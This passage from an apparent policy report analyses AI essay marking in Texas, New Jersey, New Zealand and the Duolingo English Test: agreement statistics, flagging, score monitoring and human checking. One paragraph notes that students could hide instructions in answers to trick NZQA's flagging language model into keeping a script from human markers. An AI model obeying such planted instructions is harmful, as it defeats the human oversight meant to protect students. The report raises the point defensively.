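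This puts human markers where one mark matters most, but only for students who just miss a level. They get another reading in case the mark was harsh, while students who just reach the level because of a generous mark keep their result. More students will therefore reach each level, including some who should not. A state may reasonably prefer that kind of error, but it should allow for it when comparing results with earlier years.

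A new set of tests will replace STAAR from 2027–28, according to the Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8*. Under the new law, students will take the end-of-year writing test in the first half of April and the other end-of-year tests in May, and districts must generally have results within two working days of the testing period closing. If that period closes at the end of May, human markers will have several weeks to return their marks on the writing test before the engine is due for retraining. If writing has its own deadline in April, there will hardly be time to retrain the engine.

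### New Jersey's version

New Jersey adopted a similar design, also from Cambium, in spring 2026. The company won a two-year, $58.7 million contract to run new tests for grades 3 to 10 and a high-school graduation test, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. Its proposal assumes that 25% of responses will go to trained human markers supplied by Measurement Incorporated. The state says that people will review work the system identifies as "unusual" or "borderline", and that regular checks will compare the engine's marks with human ones.

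In the year before the plan, an engine was already the only marker of about 90% of New Jersey's essays. If the 25% assumption holds, people will mark more of the state's writing under the plan than before. Critics nevertheless described the plan as a move towards AI marking, and the state's largest teachers' union wants people to do the marking. The bigger change came before the plan. Around 2016, a person and an engine marked every piece of writing, and a second person read it if the two marks differed widely.

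New Jersey also has a person review an essay if the student received the lowest possible mark on both parts of the mark scheme and is within two points of the pass mark on the test's reporting scale, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. On the graduation test, where the pass mark is 450, that means a score of 448 or 449. In this narrow group, a single wrong minimum mark could stop a student from passing.

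New Jersey released its *Spring 2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Results and Score Reports* (2026) in August and September. Its guidance for schools does not give the share of essays that people marked or how often they agreed with the engine. In Texas, the same company aimed to have people mark about 25% of essays, but they marked 28.2% overall and 37.5% for one essay, so New Jersey may need more markers than it has planned.

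## Human marking near the pass mark: records from New Zealand

Texas has people re-mark essays by students who just miss a performance level. New Zealand sends scripts from just above and just below the pass mark to human markers, and these make up more than half of its human marking. The New Zealand test assesses writing and is part of the literacy and numeracy requirement for the National Certificate of Educational Achievement, the country's main school certificate. Students usually take it in Year 10, at fourteen or fifteen. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) runs it twice a year, so students who fail can try again.

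Each student writes two pieces, one of about 150 words and one of 250 to 300. Each piece gets separate marks from 0 to 4 for accuracy (such as grammar and spelling), content, language (how well the writing suits its purpose and audience) and structure. The maximum is 16 marks for each piece and 32 for the student.

### Why NZQA chose the pass mark

NZQA first planned to check its engine much as it checked human markers. In October 2024 the education correspondent Gerritsen reported that experienced markers would review samples of students' work. By March 2025 the plan had changed. NZQA's chief executive, Grant Klinkum, wrote in an email released by NZQA that the engine and human markers had agreed about 80% of the time in a large pilot. NZQA expected 50,000 students in May. Having people re-mark the 5,000 scripts closest to the pass mark would in theory raise agreement to 83%, and re-marking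 20,000 would raise it to 93%.

The email does not define "agreement", but the word probably refers to whether a student passed, since the engine and the markers gave the same mark for individual elements only 62% of the time in the pilot. NZQA said it targeted the boundary because errors there can change a student's result and because the engine is less accurate there.

By NZQA's figures, targeting scripts near the boundary works fairly well. The engine's results would have differed from human markers' for 10,000 students, and re-marking the 20,000 scripts nearest the boundary would have resolved 6,500 of those differences. Re-marking a random 20,000 would have resolved 4,000 and raised agreement to 88%. With only 5,000 scripts, targeting would have had almost no advantage over a random sample, which would have given 82% agreement.

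However, the 93% figure counts every script that a person re-marked as agreed. Klinkum later told School News (2025) that AI marking plus 40% check-marking gave agreement "far higher than human-to-human". That comparison is unfair, because a second person would sometimes disagree with the check-marker too. Klinkum's email gave three rough measures of how often human markers agree, taken from other exams and from work marked in schools, ranging from 75% to 87%. If check-markers agree with other people at those rates, the combined system would agree with a second human marker about 83% to 88% of the time. That would still be higher than the rate for two human markers, but only by 1 to 8 percentage points.

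### From a pilot to NZQA's own engine

| Assessment | Engine that gave the live marks | Students whose writing people marked |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 pilot | None | All of the roughly 36,000 in the pilot |
| May 2025 | Commercial engine | 20,128 (36%) |
| September 2025 | Commercial engine | About 15,000 |
| May 2026 | NZQA's own engine | About 16,500 (30%) |

In the 2024 pilot, the engine re-marked work that people had already marked, and students received the human marks. NZQA aimed for over 90% of the engine's element marks to be within one point of the human mark. This target was not demanding on a five-point scale where most students get 2 or 3.

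The engine first marked a live assessment in May 2025. RNZ's *Artificial intelligence exam-marking on the way for Year 10 writing tests* (2025) reported that Klinkum had assured MPs that the human mark would prevail if it differed from the engine's. NZQA hired 43 experienced markers, who could not see the engine's marks. They marked every script that was flagged as low-confidence or was near the boundary. If only one of a student's pieces met the criteria, they marked both. Each marker handled the work of about 470 students on average.

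The main benefit was speed. NZQA expected marking to take five weeks instead of nine, although school holidays would delay the results further because students who fail need their school's support. It later said the May results had come out 3.5 weeks sooner, which gave those students longer to prepare for their next attempt. According to NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*, results in 2025 came 3.5 to 4.5 weeks sooner than in 2024 because of both the engine and other improvements. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from AI. Klinkum expected no savings in the short to medium term, because connecting the engine to existing systems would cost more than was saved on markers.

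Meanwhile, NZQA was building its own engine. In September 2025 a commercial engine still gave the live marks and NZQA's engine served only for quality assurance. NZQA's engine took over in May 2026, when people marked three groups of scripts:

- about 5,500 that the software had flagged, either for low confidence or because the writing suggested a risk to someone's safety
- up to 1,000 to which the engine had given very low or very high marks
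- about 10,000 near the pass mark.

The engine alone marked the work of the other 38,500 or so students.

English exam boards may be interested in how NZQA handles new questions. Most of the American engines described earlier are trained on human-marked answers to each question. NZQA instead trains one model for the shorter piece and another for the longer one, using scripts from earlier assessments. This probably works because the same four elements apply to every question and students need no subject knowledge. It would be much harder in history or chemistry. Klinkum also warned that the writing test's tightly defined criteria made it more suitable for AI marking than ordinary exams.

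### How often the engine and people agreed

The New Zealand Council for Educational Research evaluated the May 2026 results at NZQA's request. In *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, Dong and Darr (2026) compared engine and human marks on 32,406 pieces of writing and concluded that the engine was fit for continued use. Marks for individual elements agreed exactly in 79.6% of cases, with an average quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.763. About 0.2% of element marks differed by two or more.

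Exact agreement is hard to interpret without a baseline, because people gave most of these pieces the same few marks. The table averages Dong and Darr's figures over the four questions (students sat the test in one of two weeks, with two questions each week). The middle column, calculated from their counts, shows how often an imaginary engine would match the human mark if it gave every student the most common human mark for that element and question.

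| Element | Exact agreement | Agreement if everyone got the most common mark | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 54% | 0.67 |
| Content | 83% | 74% | 0.79 |
| Language | 84% | 78% | 0.81 |
| Structure | 82% | 74% | 0.79 |

Across all four elements, the imaginary engine would match human markers 70% of the time without reading the answers. Its QWK would be zero, so QWK gives a better idea of what the real engine adds.

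Accuracy was the weakest element. After rounding, the engine gave 2 where the human marker gave 3 on 4,959 pieces, and gave 3 where the human gave 2 on 2,634. The engine was also slightly stricter overall, averaging 10.57 out of 16 per piece, compared with 10.86 for human markers. Over two pieces, a student would lose about 0.6 of a mark out of 32 on average.

The automated total for a piece was within one mark of the human total 84.5% of the time but matched it exactly only 40.1% of the time. One mark can decide whether a student at the boundary passes. Dong and Darr do not report how often human marking changed a fail to a pass or the reverse, which is the most useful figure for judging a design built around the pass mark.

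They also had no second human mark on the same scripts. An earlier evaluation, *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance* (Dong, Darr and Lawes, 2026), found that the engine agreed with human markers more closely than human markers usually agree with each other. The benchmark for human agreement was a QWK of about 0.6, drawn from published research and from 3,821 double-marked essays in a different writing assessment. NZQA's markers may agree more closely than that because they are experienced and use tightly defined criteria.

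### Evidence from before the engine went live

The earlier evaluation, published in February 2026, tested NZQA's engine on scripts from the 2024 pilot and May 2025. On the May scripts, the engine's exact agreement was 79.7% and its QWK was 0.717. The commercial engine that marked those students' work had an exact agreement of 64.9%. Dong and colleagues counted marks of 0 and 1 as the same, which makes agreement slightly easier, but this can hardly explain a gap of almost 15 percentage points.

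A bigger worry is that the engine may already have been trained on these scripts. Dong and colleagues assumed that it had not. The technology company ClearPoint also examined the engine for NZQA. Its *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026) gives 38,689 as the number of May 2025 responses used to test the engine, and elsewhere as the number used to train it. This could be a slip, but if the engine was trained on those responses, the February figures are too favourable. The May 2026 figures avoid this problem because the engine marked those scripts before people did.

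ClearPoint's own test also shows how much QWK depends on which scripts are included. On almost the same May 2025 data, ClearPoint calculated a QWK of 0.81 to 0.87, depending on the element. Dong and colleagues removed answers with no text and merged the two lowest marks, which probably explains most of the difference between the two sets of results. An engine and a person will both give a blank page zero, and this agreement raises QWK.

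### One overall impression, marked three times

Human markers often find that a student has good ideas but expresses them poorly, or the reverse. NZQA's engine makes this distinction much less often. In May 2026, its rounded marks for content, language and structure correlated with each other at 0.90 to 0.93, while the human marks correlated at 0.61 to 0.63. Before rounding, the engine's correlations were 0.79 to 0.90, still well above the human ones.

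Suppose a student has an excellent idea, explains it in a sensible order and uses language that doesn't suit the audience. A human marker might give 4 for content, 3 for structure and 2 for language. An engine that mostly responds to overall quality might give 3 for each. Both totals are 9, so a comparison of totals would show perfect agreement, even though the engine's marks don't reflect the student's main strength or weakness.

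This matters most to students who fail and want to know what to work on. A teacher who relied on the engine's marks could conclude that such a student needs to improve everything a little. Dong and Darr suggest training the engine on more scripts with uneven marks and checking whether its correlations move closer to the human ones.

The problem can also affect the total. The engine's mark for a single element typically differed from the human mark by 0.455. If errors on the four elements were unrelated, totals would typically differ by

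$$\sqrt{4} \times 0.455 = 0.91$$

The actual figure was 1.20, so errors tended to go in the same direction on several elements. Some of this will be due to human markers, since a generous marker may be generous on everything. But the engine's totals were also more spread out than the human totals, even though its marks for each element were less spread out. We would expect this if the engine derives several marks from one overall assessment.

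The correlations between the engine's marks for content, language and structure have grown, reaching 0.81 to 0.83 in May 2025. The same correlations in the human marks rose too, so Dong and Darr could not tell whether retraining caused the increase. NZQA should find out before it retrains the engine again.

### Small differences between groups

Dong and Darr found no substantial differences between student groups in how closely the engine matched human markers. Exact agreement was 80.7% for Māori students and 79.1% for others, and 79.6% for both Pacific and non-Pacific students. The largest change the engine made to the gap between two groups' average marks was 0.055 of a mark per element, between students facing fewer socioeconomic barriers and those facing more.

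However, the engine's gap was wider than the human gap in 23 of Dong and Darr's 24 group comparisons. These comparisons overlap, so they are weaker evidence than 23 separate results would be. For the second week's students, the extra gap between those facing fewer and more barriers totals about 0.4 of a mark out of 32. This would change few results, but it would be worth watching whether it grows.

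One of the tables seems to contain the wrong figures. It shows exact agreement of between 70% and 74% for the three socioeconomic groups, which make up 87% of the pieces. Even with perfect agreement on the remaining 13%, overall agreement could not reach 79.6%. The figures look more like those from September 2025, when overall agreement was 72.7%.

Dong and Darr did not report results for students with disabilities. They also had no gender recorded for almost half of the pieces.

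### Errors far from the pass mark

A large error can move a script's mark outside the range near the boundary that humans check, as the missing second pages did in the invented exam. In NZQA's records, Dong and colleagues found six essays from May 2025 on which the engine and the human marker differed by more than two points on an element. In each case, the software had cut off or lost part of the text before the engine marked it.

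People found those errors partly because a different engine had chosen the scripts for human marking. The commercial engine had placed these essays near the boundary or flagged them, so people marked them, and their marks revealed the mistakes made by NZQA's engine. Since May 2026 the same engine has both marked the scripts and determined which are near the boundary. If it now processes only half of a good essay, a person will probably read that essay only if the software flags it. NZQA says its new checks will identify problems with essay text.

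ClearPoint found another risk that human marking might not catch. NZQA reconstructed students' final answers from snapshots that the exam software saved every 30 seconds to five minutes, and it had no certain record of which snapshot was final. ClearPoint said this affected human marking as well as the engine's. A human marker and the engine could therefore agree on the mark for a version of the essay that the student had later improved.

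Much therefore depends on how well the flags work. Texas calculates its low-confidence flag from how often its engine has matched human markers in the past. NZQA's flagging relies partly on a general-purpose language model, which judges whether an answer is on topic and whether it suggests harmful intent. In a test on 1,000 answers, every answer that the model called off topic really was, but this doesn't show how many off-topic answers it missed. Dong and Darr were also unsure whether the check would catch a student who had copied out the question.

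A student might also try to manipulate the flag by hiding instructions in an answer. NZQA said in 2025 that such instructions could not affect its scoring model because it had been trained on human marks, which is plausible for a model that only produces scores. But the language model used for flagging follows instructions, and Dong and Darr warn that students could try to exploit this. A hidden instruction could keep the script from reaching a human marker even if it did not raise the mark.

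### What the proposed changes would save and lose

Dong and Darr recommend that NZQA consider adding a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts. The agreement figures for May 2026 come from scripts that NZQA picked because they were flagged, extreme or near the boundary, so the figures may not apply to other scripts. With 1,000 random scripts, NZQA could estimate exact agreement to within about 2.5 percentage points. It would also have some chance of finding marking faults in scripts far from the pass mark.

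About 300 of the 1,000 scripts would already be among the 16,500 that people mark, so the extra work would be only about 700 scripts, or 4%. Having a second person mark all 1,000 would add another 6% and would finally show how often NZQA's own markers agree.

NZQA could find some of the time needed by no longer sending blank answers to people. In September 2025, 1,360 of the flagged answers were blank, about a quarter. Blank answers take only seconds to mark, so this would save less than a quarter of the marking time. It would be sensible for software to check the saved snapshots first, in case the system lost something a student wrote.

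Dong and Darr also suggest that NZQA could reduce the group of scripts that people mark near the pass mark, since the engine and people agree so closely. Halving the group would remove 5,000 scripts from human marking, or about 30% of the total. The effect on results is harder to estimate, because high agreement on marks does not guarantee the same result at the boundary. In Klinkum's 2025 projection, extending human marking from 5,000 scripts to 20,000 resolved about 5,000 more disagreements, or one for every three extra scripts. The rate is probably lower for NZQA's current engine. Before reducing the group, NZQA should calculate how many results people changed at each distance from the cut score, which it can do with the marks it already has.

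The other suggestion is to have people review the engine's marks on these scripts instead of marking the scripts blind. Reviewers would still have to read both pieces, so they would mainly be spared the work of deciding eight marks from scratch. They might also defer to the engine, a risk that experiments on blind and sighted checking have tested. Because an unchanged mark could reflect that deference, NZQA would lose its independent measure of agreement for the largest group of scripts.

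Sighted review could also harm the engine. After September 2025, NZQA chose about 12,000 human-marked pieces for retraining. If future human marks start from the engine's marks, the engine will be trained partly on its own marks, and its errors may become harder to remove. It would be safer to save time by having people mark fewer pieces, still blind.

### Whether NZQA was ready

ClearPoint examined the engine in September and October 2025, while it was still a prototype. It found that the design was sound but the preparations for live use were incomplete. NZQA had no system for detecting drift and had not documented how it would handle incidents or return to an earlier version of the engine. Staff also had to transfer low-confidence flags by hand, so a mistake could leave a flagged script without a human marker. ClearPoint published these findings in March 2026, two months before the engine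 went live.

By August, NZQA had addressed seven of the nine recommendations, according to ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Technical Review Report* (2026). Four people now have to approve each new version of the engine, and staff check the results by hand before sending them on. The instructions for diagnosing and repairing faults were unfinished, and NZQA had not set thresholds for when a difference between groups should cause concern. Without thresholds, a slowly widening gap would be easy to explain away.

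NZQA also had no way to re-mark scripts with an earlier version of the engine. If a school disputed a mark after the engine had been retrained, NZQA might not be able to reproduce that mark.

NZQA had also dropped a tool meant to explain the engine's marks. It classed AI marking as medium-risk and saw no need to explain marks to individual students, whereas the EU's AI Act treats such systems as high-risk. Schools can ask NZQA to confirm a result they doubt. For most students, that would be the first time a person could read their work and give reasons for the mark.

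## Monitoring score statistics: the Duolingo English Test

In New Zealand, people marked the writing of about 30% of students in May 2026. On the Duolingo English Test, by contrast, a scoring engine marks every answer, and people do not routinely re-mark any before the results go out. Instead, specialists monitor the score statistics. Universities use the test to judge whether applicants know enough English to study in it, and over 5,900 academic programmes accept it, according to the *Duolingo English Test Technical Manual* (Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025).

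Students can take the test online at any time, usually at home, and it lasts about an hour. Most of the reading and listening questions have right answers, and the software chooses harder or easier ones depending on how the student is doing. Students also speak and write at greater length, for example by describing a photograph or spending five minutes on a short essay. In a traditional exam, an examiner would judge these answers.

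### Why Duolingo monitors instead of re-marking

GCSE examiners have several weeks to mark after the exams. The Duolingo test has no set exam day, and Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers, 2026* (2026) says that results are available within two days. The test produced 467,174 certified results between July 2024 and June 2025, or about 1,280 a day.

A second marker would need up to ten minutes just to listen to one student's spoken answers. If marking the speaking and writing took 20 minutes per student, Duolingo would need about 60 people marking for seven hours every day of the year to second-mark every student.

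Human proctors already check tests for cheating before Duolingo releases the results, so someone could also mark the answers within the two-day limit. Cost is probably the bigger obstacle for a test that Duolingo promotes as affordable. But second-marking a random 1% of tests would take only about four hours a day and produce nearly 400 double-marked tests a month.

### How the engine marks speaking and writing

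Duolingo's engine is mainly feature-based. Naismith and colleagues say it measures, for example, how closely an answer's meaning matches the question, what share of its words are advanced, how complex its sentences are, and how fast the student speaks. A language model trained on experts' ratings estimates how coherent the answer is.

Burstein, LaFlair and colleagues (2024) explain in *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* that Duolingo can split each mark into the contributions of these features. Duolingo could therefore tell that vocabulary raised a student's mark and grammar lowered it, but not whether the student made a good argument.

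The engine also gives very low marks to answers it identifies as off topic, repetitive or nearly empty, whereas New Zealand sends answers flagged as off topic to human markers.

Each student gets separate scores for speaking, writing, reading and listening, on a scale from 10 to 160, and the overall score is the average of the four. An error of 20 points in writing therefore changes the overall score by only 5. Averaging protects students from some of the engine's mistakes but also makes them harder to see in the overall scores.

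### What the monitoring system tracks

Duolingo's monitoring system is called AQuAA (Analytics for Quality Assurance in Assessment). Liao and colleagues described it in 2021 as a dashboard with five groups of statistics, and the 2025 manual lists the same five. The last column of the table gives an example of how each group could help reveal a marking fault.

| Group | What AQuAA tracks | How it could help |
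|---|---|---|
| Scores | Averages, spreads, reliability, correlations between parts of the test and with other tests | Writing scores rise while reading scores stay the same |
| Test takers | Country, first language, gender, age, reason for taking the test | No change here makes a change in the engine more likely |
| Repeat takers | Both scores of people who take the test twice within 30 days | People who retake the test after an engine update gain more than usual |
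| Questions | Difficulty, response time, how well each question separates strong and weak students | Answers to one question get unusually low marks |
| Exposure | The share of tests in which each question appears | A rise in marks on an overused question may come from a leak, not from the engine |

The system imports new data and recalculates the statistics every day. It also checks the data for impossible values, such as a negative response time.

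Duolingo monitors its stock of questions separately. A student who has seen a writing question in advance can memorise an answer, so even an accurate mark from the engine may misrepresent the student's English. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (von Davier, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the stock by dividing the number of questions of each type by the number used in one test. It recommends a result of at least 20 for high-stakes tests and proposes adjusting for uneven use. If the result is 40 but the software keeps choosing the same few questions, the stock may be worth only 10 complete tests.

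AQuAA mainly analyses groups, but a third system, still in development in June 2026, will look for discrepancies within one person's test. This could help to catch individual marking errors, for instance when someone's writing score is far below their other scores.

### When a change raises an alert

AQuAA allows for changes in who takes the test by predicting each day's average from test takers' backgrounds. The actual average minus the prediction is the residual, $r$, which the system compares with the residuals of the last 30 days:

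$$Z = \frac{r - M_{30}}{S_{30}}$$

$M_{30}$ is the average of the residuals over those 30 days and $S_{30}$ is their standard deviation. In the example in *Maintaining and monitoring quality of a continuously administered digital assessment*, the system flags a day if $Z$ is above 2.5 or below −2.5. If the system predicts an average of 112 and the actual average is 115, the residual is 3. If recent residuals have averaged 0.4 with a standard deviation of 1, $Z$ is 2.6 and the system flags the day.

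Even if nothing is wrong and the residuals follow a normal distribution, one statistic will trigger about four or five alerts a year. Applying the rule to the overall score and to each of the 13 types of task would produce more than one false alarm a week for someone to sort through.

Real faults can also be too small to raise an alert. Going by the manual's reliability figures, overall scores have a standard deviation of about 22, so the average of 1,280 tests varies by about 0.6 from day to day by chance. The average would have to shift by roughly 1.5 points to raise an alert. If only the writing marks were wrong, everybody's writing score would have to be out by about 6 points. A fault that took 40 points off the writing scores of one student in a hundred would lower the overall average by 0.1.

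AQuAA has a more sensitive check for such cases, which compares the average for each type of task with the same students' scores on the rest of the test. Most reading questions have right answers, so a fault in the writing engine cannot affect them, and reviewers can use them as a stable comparison for the writing marks. But a leaked writing question would also raise only the writing scores, so the reviewers would still have to find the cause.

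The 30-day comparison is also poor at detecting steady drift. If the engine became more generous by the same amount every day, the baseline would rise with it. Today's residual would be 15.5 days' worth of drift above the 30-day average, but the drift would also give the residuals a standard deviation of at least 8.7 days' worth. $Z$ would then be at most about 1.8, so steady drift at any speed could not raise an alert unless random variation pushed $Z$ higher.

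A sudden, lasting change is easier to catch, but only at first. If the residual jumps by three standard deviations and stays there, $Z$ averages 3 on the first day. By the sixth day it falls to about 1.7 because the baseline now includes the new scores.

A short baseline makes sense for a test whose population keeps changing. Besides the daily alerts, reviewers look at trend lines, which could reveal gradual drift. An engine that combines fixed measurements should not drift by itself. The marks are more likely to change because Duolingo updates the engine or because students start to write differently. Having the engine re-mark a fixed set of old answers after each update would separate these two causes with almost no effort.

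### An alert in late October

*Maintaining and monitoring quality* describes one alert from start to finish. One day in late October, the average score was higher than the system had predicted. Staff who work with universities pointed out that many institutions had an early application deadline on 1 November. The reviewers suspected that the deadline had brought in a different group of students, and worked out what else they should see if that was true.

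Scores should have risen at the same time the year before. The rise should stop after the deadline. More test takers should say they were using the test to apply for undergraduate or graduate study. The data fitted all three predictions, so the reviewers had no reason to suspect a fault.

Their explanation is plausible, but the third prediction is weak evidence for it. The system's predicted average already accounts for people's reasons for taking the test, so an increase in applicants could explain the unexpected rise only if these applicants were also better at English than others with similar backgrounds. The timing is better evidence, although a rise in cheating before the deadline could produce the same pattern.

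None of the three checks involved marking any answers. Second-marking a few hundred answers from those days and from earlier in October would have tested for a marking fault directly.

One false alarm does not show how well AQuAA detects real faults. Duolingo could test this by adding artificial errors to old scores and counting how many it detects, much as ETS deliberately biased e-rater to see the effect.

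### What the reviewers can do

Alerts go out automatically, with a severity level and a note of any recent event that might explain them. Testing specialists also meet every week to review the statistics, including any odd patterns that did not raise an alert. They may bring in experts on security, question writing or university admissions. If they find a real problem, they decide how urgent it is, fix it and record it. If the system should have raised an alert but didn't, they adjust the system.

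Most of AQuAA's analyses use results that Duolingo has already certified, so students may have sent their scores to universities before a fault is found. A week's delay in finding it would mean about 9,000 more certified results. *Maintaining and monitoring quality* does not explain when Duolingo would re-mark or withdraw scores after finding a fault. An exam board that copied this design should decide in advance when it would do so.

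Duolingo has more control when it changes the test itself. Several experts must review evidence of a new scoring model's accuracy and fairness before approving it. Around a major update, the company makes no other changes to the test's core software and pauses marketing that might attract different students. It then compares scores from just before and just after the update, including those of people who took the test both times.

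This is a good way to keep the population stable while the test changes. However, Duolingo scales the new version's scores to match the old distribution. A new engine could give some students higher marks and others lower ones without changing the average or the spread. Repeat takers' scores are more informative because they would reveal large individual changes.

### Where people still mark

Duolingo pays people to mark some speaking and writing, but it uses their marks to train and test the engine. Naismith and colleagues report that these raters have taught English to adults for at least five years. They must pass a certification test, and Duolingo monitors how severe and consistent they are.

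The company evaluated its writing engine on 2,460 tests and its speaking engine on 1,922. A person rated one or two answers from each test. The table shows the correlations, where 1 would mean that two sets of marks rise and fall together perfectly.

| Answers | Engine and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Writing | 0.85 | 0.87 |

These figures are good, though the comparison slightly favours the engine. Its marks were compared with a person's average over up to two answers, which evens out some inconsistency, while the figures for two people come from single answers. If good writers also tend to write more complex sentences, an engine could match human marks closely by measuring complexity. The figures therefore cannot establish Naismith and colleagues' conclusion that the engine must be giving the same weight as people to the same qualities.

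A correlation also doesn't show whether an engine marks too generously overall. Even if the engine's marks have the same average and spread as a person's, a correlation of 0.85 means the two marks typically differ by about half a standard deviation.

Duolingo's guide for teachers says that the engine agreed with people "about 85% of the time". The guide seems to mistake the correlation for the percentage of marks that match. The ten invented scripts at the start of this report have a correlation of 0.76, but only six of the ten marks match.

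The writing test also used fairly old answers, from before Duolingo added a task in which students summarise a conversation. That task was already part of the test in July 2024, a year before the manual came out. The figure of 0.85 therefore does not cover a task that now counts towards the writing score, and it does not measure how well the engine marks the way students write today. Checking a small random sample every month would keep the figure up to date.

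To check for bias, Duolingo tests the writing engine on answers from roughly equal numbers of men and women with seven different first languages. It looks for differences in the marks the engine gives these groups for equally good answers. If human raters decide which answers are equally good, the check will miss any bias they share with the engine.

### What the reliability figures mean

The overall score has a reliability of 0.96, based on people who took the test twice within a week. Duolingo weighted their results to resemble those of all first-time test takers. Writing has a reliability of 0.93 and speaking 0.94.

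The standard error of the overall score is 4.4 points. Ignoring rounding, a student who would average 125 over many attempts would therefore miss a university's requirement of 120 about one time in eight.

High reliability means that students who take the test twice get similar scores, but both scores could be wrong. If the engine scores a student's style of writing too low, it will probably do so on both attempts, which makes the test look more reliable.

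Comparisons with other exams do not depend on Duolingo's own raters. Among 1,943 people who also took IELTS, a rival English test, within about three months, the correlation between scores on the two tests was 0.73 overall and 0.54 for writing. The tests set different tasks, and people's English may change in three months, so differences between the scores are not necessarily due to the engine. Still, a university should not assume that an applicant would get an equivalent writing score on both tests.

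Nearly all these figures come from Duolingo, which sells the test. Outside researchers have mainly studied how students do after admission. Duolingo's manual cites a peer-reviewed study by McGehee and Isbell at the University of Hawai‘i at Mānoa as finding that students admitted with Duolingo scores earned grades comparable to those of students who took other English tests. This is reassuring for universities but weak evidence about marking, because grades depend on much more than English.

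### Criticism from competitors and others

The most detailed recent criticism is Cushing's (2025) *Testing Academic Language Proficiency*, published by ETS, which owns the rival TOEFL. Cushing argues that Duolingo's commitment to automated questions and scoring limits how well it can test academic English. No task allows more than five minutes for a piece of writing, so students have little chance to plan or revise. They also don't have to combine information from several sources, as they would have to at university.

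Cushing finds it unclear how the engine's marks relate to Duolingo's published criteria. For example, the criteria for content include how well a student develops ideas, but the manual describes only one measurement of content, relevance to the question. Duolingo advised students to "Vary your sentence structure and word choice as much as possible", which Cushing takes as a sign that the engine gives these a lot of weight.

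If that is right, monitoring would not reveal the problem, because AQuAA detects changes and this fault would have been there from the beginning. An engine that always rewards varied vocabulary more than a well-developed argument will produce steady averages, steady correlations and high reliability.

Cushing worked from public documents and practice tests, not from students' marked answers, so the report gives reasonable grounds for suspicion but does not show that the marks are wrong. ETS, which published the report, competes with Duolingo and has an obvious interest in the conclusion. IELTS, another competitor, published an earlier comparison, Cushing and Ren's *Comparison of IELTS Academic and Duolingo English Test* (2022). One of the contrasts in the ETS report may also be out of date, since it is no longer clear that people mark every TOEFL response.

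Duolingo does not appear to have replied directly to the ETS report, but its 2026 guide for teachers addresses part of the complaint. The guide explains the marking criteria and includes 18 real answers with their scores and comments. In it, Duolingo also acknowledges that the engine uses features of the language as clues rather than judging answers as a person would. The comments may therefore describe an answer accurately without explaining how the engine reached its mark.

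Duolingo did reply to an article by Bruce and colleagues in *ELT Journal*, which suggested that universities using new online tests had admitted students with poor English. According to TOEFL Resources, the company objected that the article relied on the opinions of university staff and had no data on students' marks. It added that few of the universities in the study used its test, and that several of the researchers had not adequately disclosed links to the owners of IELTS. These are fair objections to blaming Duolingo for the admissions, but they do not address Cushing's questions about how the engine marks.

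### If a student doubts a score

Duolingo does not appear to offer a human re-mark to students who think their score is too low. The appeals described in its rules concern cheating and other violations. But Duolingo's *What are the consequences for violating the rules* says that students cannot appeal a result rejected for an ordinary rule violation, though they may retake the test if they have attempts left.

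A student who already has a certified result must buy another test to get a new one. Retaking the test is quick, but it is a poor way to check the first score. Two overall scores for the same person typically differ by about 6 points through chance alone, so a higher second score does not prove that the first was wrong. The same engine also marks both tests, so if it undervalues the student's writing, a second test will not correct the error.

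Universities receive one piece of the student's writing and a recording of them speaking. An admissions officer who doubts a score can review these and form a separate opinion. That may help the student at that university, but it does not change the score other universities see.

Pearson's PTE, another English test marked by machine, gives students a better option. For a fee, a human expert will mark the entire test again, according to Pearson's *Requesting a PTE Rescore or Technical Review*. The new score replaces the old one even if it is lower. The fee and the risk will put some students off, but the others get a person's judgement of their own answers. Duolingo could offer the same service without delaying anyone else's results.

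## Experiments and trials with people who check AI marks

Second marking protects students only if the second marker forms an independent view. That independence would be at risk if NZQA switched its second markers from blind marking to reviewing its engine's marks.

Suppose a marker working alone would give an essay $h$, and the engine gave it $e$. If seeing the engine's mark pulls the marker a share $w$ of the way towards it, the marker will record

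$$h + w(e - h)$$

For the essay with the bad spelling, $h$ is 5 and $e$ is 3, so a marker pulled halfway towards $e$ records 4. The student gets back only one of the two lost marks. The one-mark gap between 4 and 3 is also too small to send the essay to an expert under the rules in Texas or Massachusetts.

The pull also makes the engine look better. On the ten invented scripts used earlier to explain QWK, a pull of one half would raise QWK from 0.72 to 0.91 without any improvement in the engine.

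### A wrong mark shown to 1,339 teachers

There appears to be no published trial in which some markers see an AI's mark and others mark the same work without it. The closest is a survey experiment in Greece, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). All 1,339 teachers saw a wrong mark. The researchers told about half that a colleague had given it and the rest that an AI system had.

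Each teacher read one piece of student work with five elements, along with a list of which ones were correct. The fair mark was 8 out of 10 for work with four correct elements and 2 for work with one. The mark on the screen was 5 in both cases, so a teacher who kept it would be 3 marks off. The table shows how far the teachers' marks were from the fair mark on average.

| Mark shown | Fair mark | Gap if "a colleague" gave the 5 | Gap if "AI" gave the 5 |
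|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too generous) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

If these teachers would otherwise have given the fair mark, the suggested mark of 5 moved their marks about halfway from the fair mark to 5 when it was too harsh, and slightly over 60% of the way when it was too generous. The true effect is probably smaller, because some teachers might have given a weak student more than 2 anyway. The study had no group that marked without a suggested mark, so it is unclear how many would have done so.

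The AI label made a difference only when the mark was too harsh. When teachers thought a colleague had made the mistake, 1.38 marks of the error remained. The raw difference with the AI label was 0.20 of a mark, or 14%. Goulas and colleagues' headline figure is 22%, because the difference rises to 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50) after they adjust for the teachers' subject, region and other characteristics. Adjustments should not matter much in a randomised experiment, so 14% is the more cautious estimate. Both differences are small compared with the 1.38 marks.

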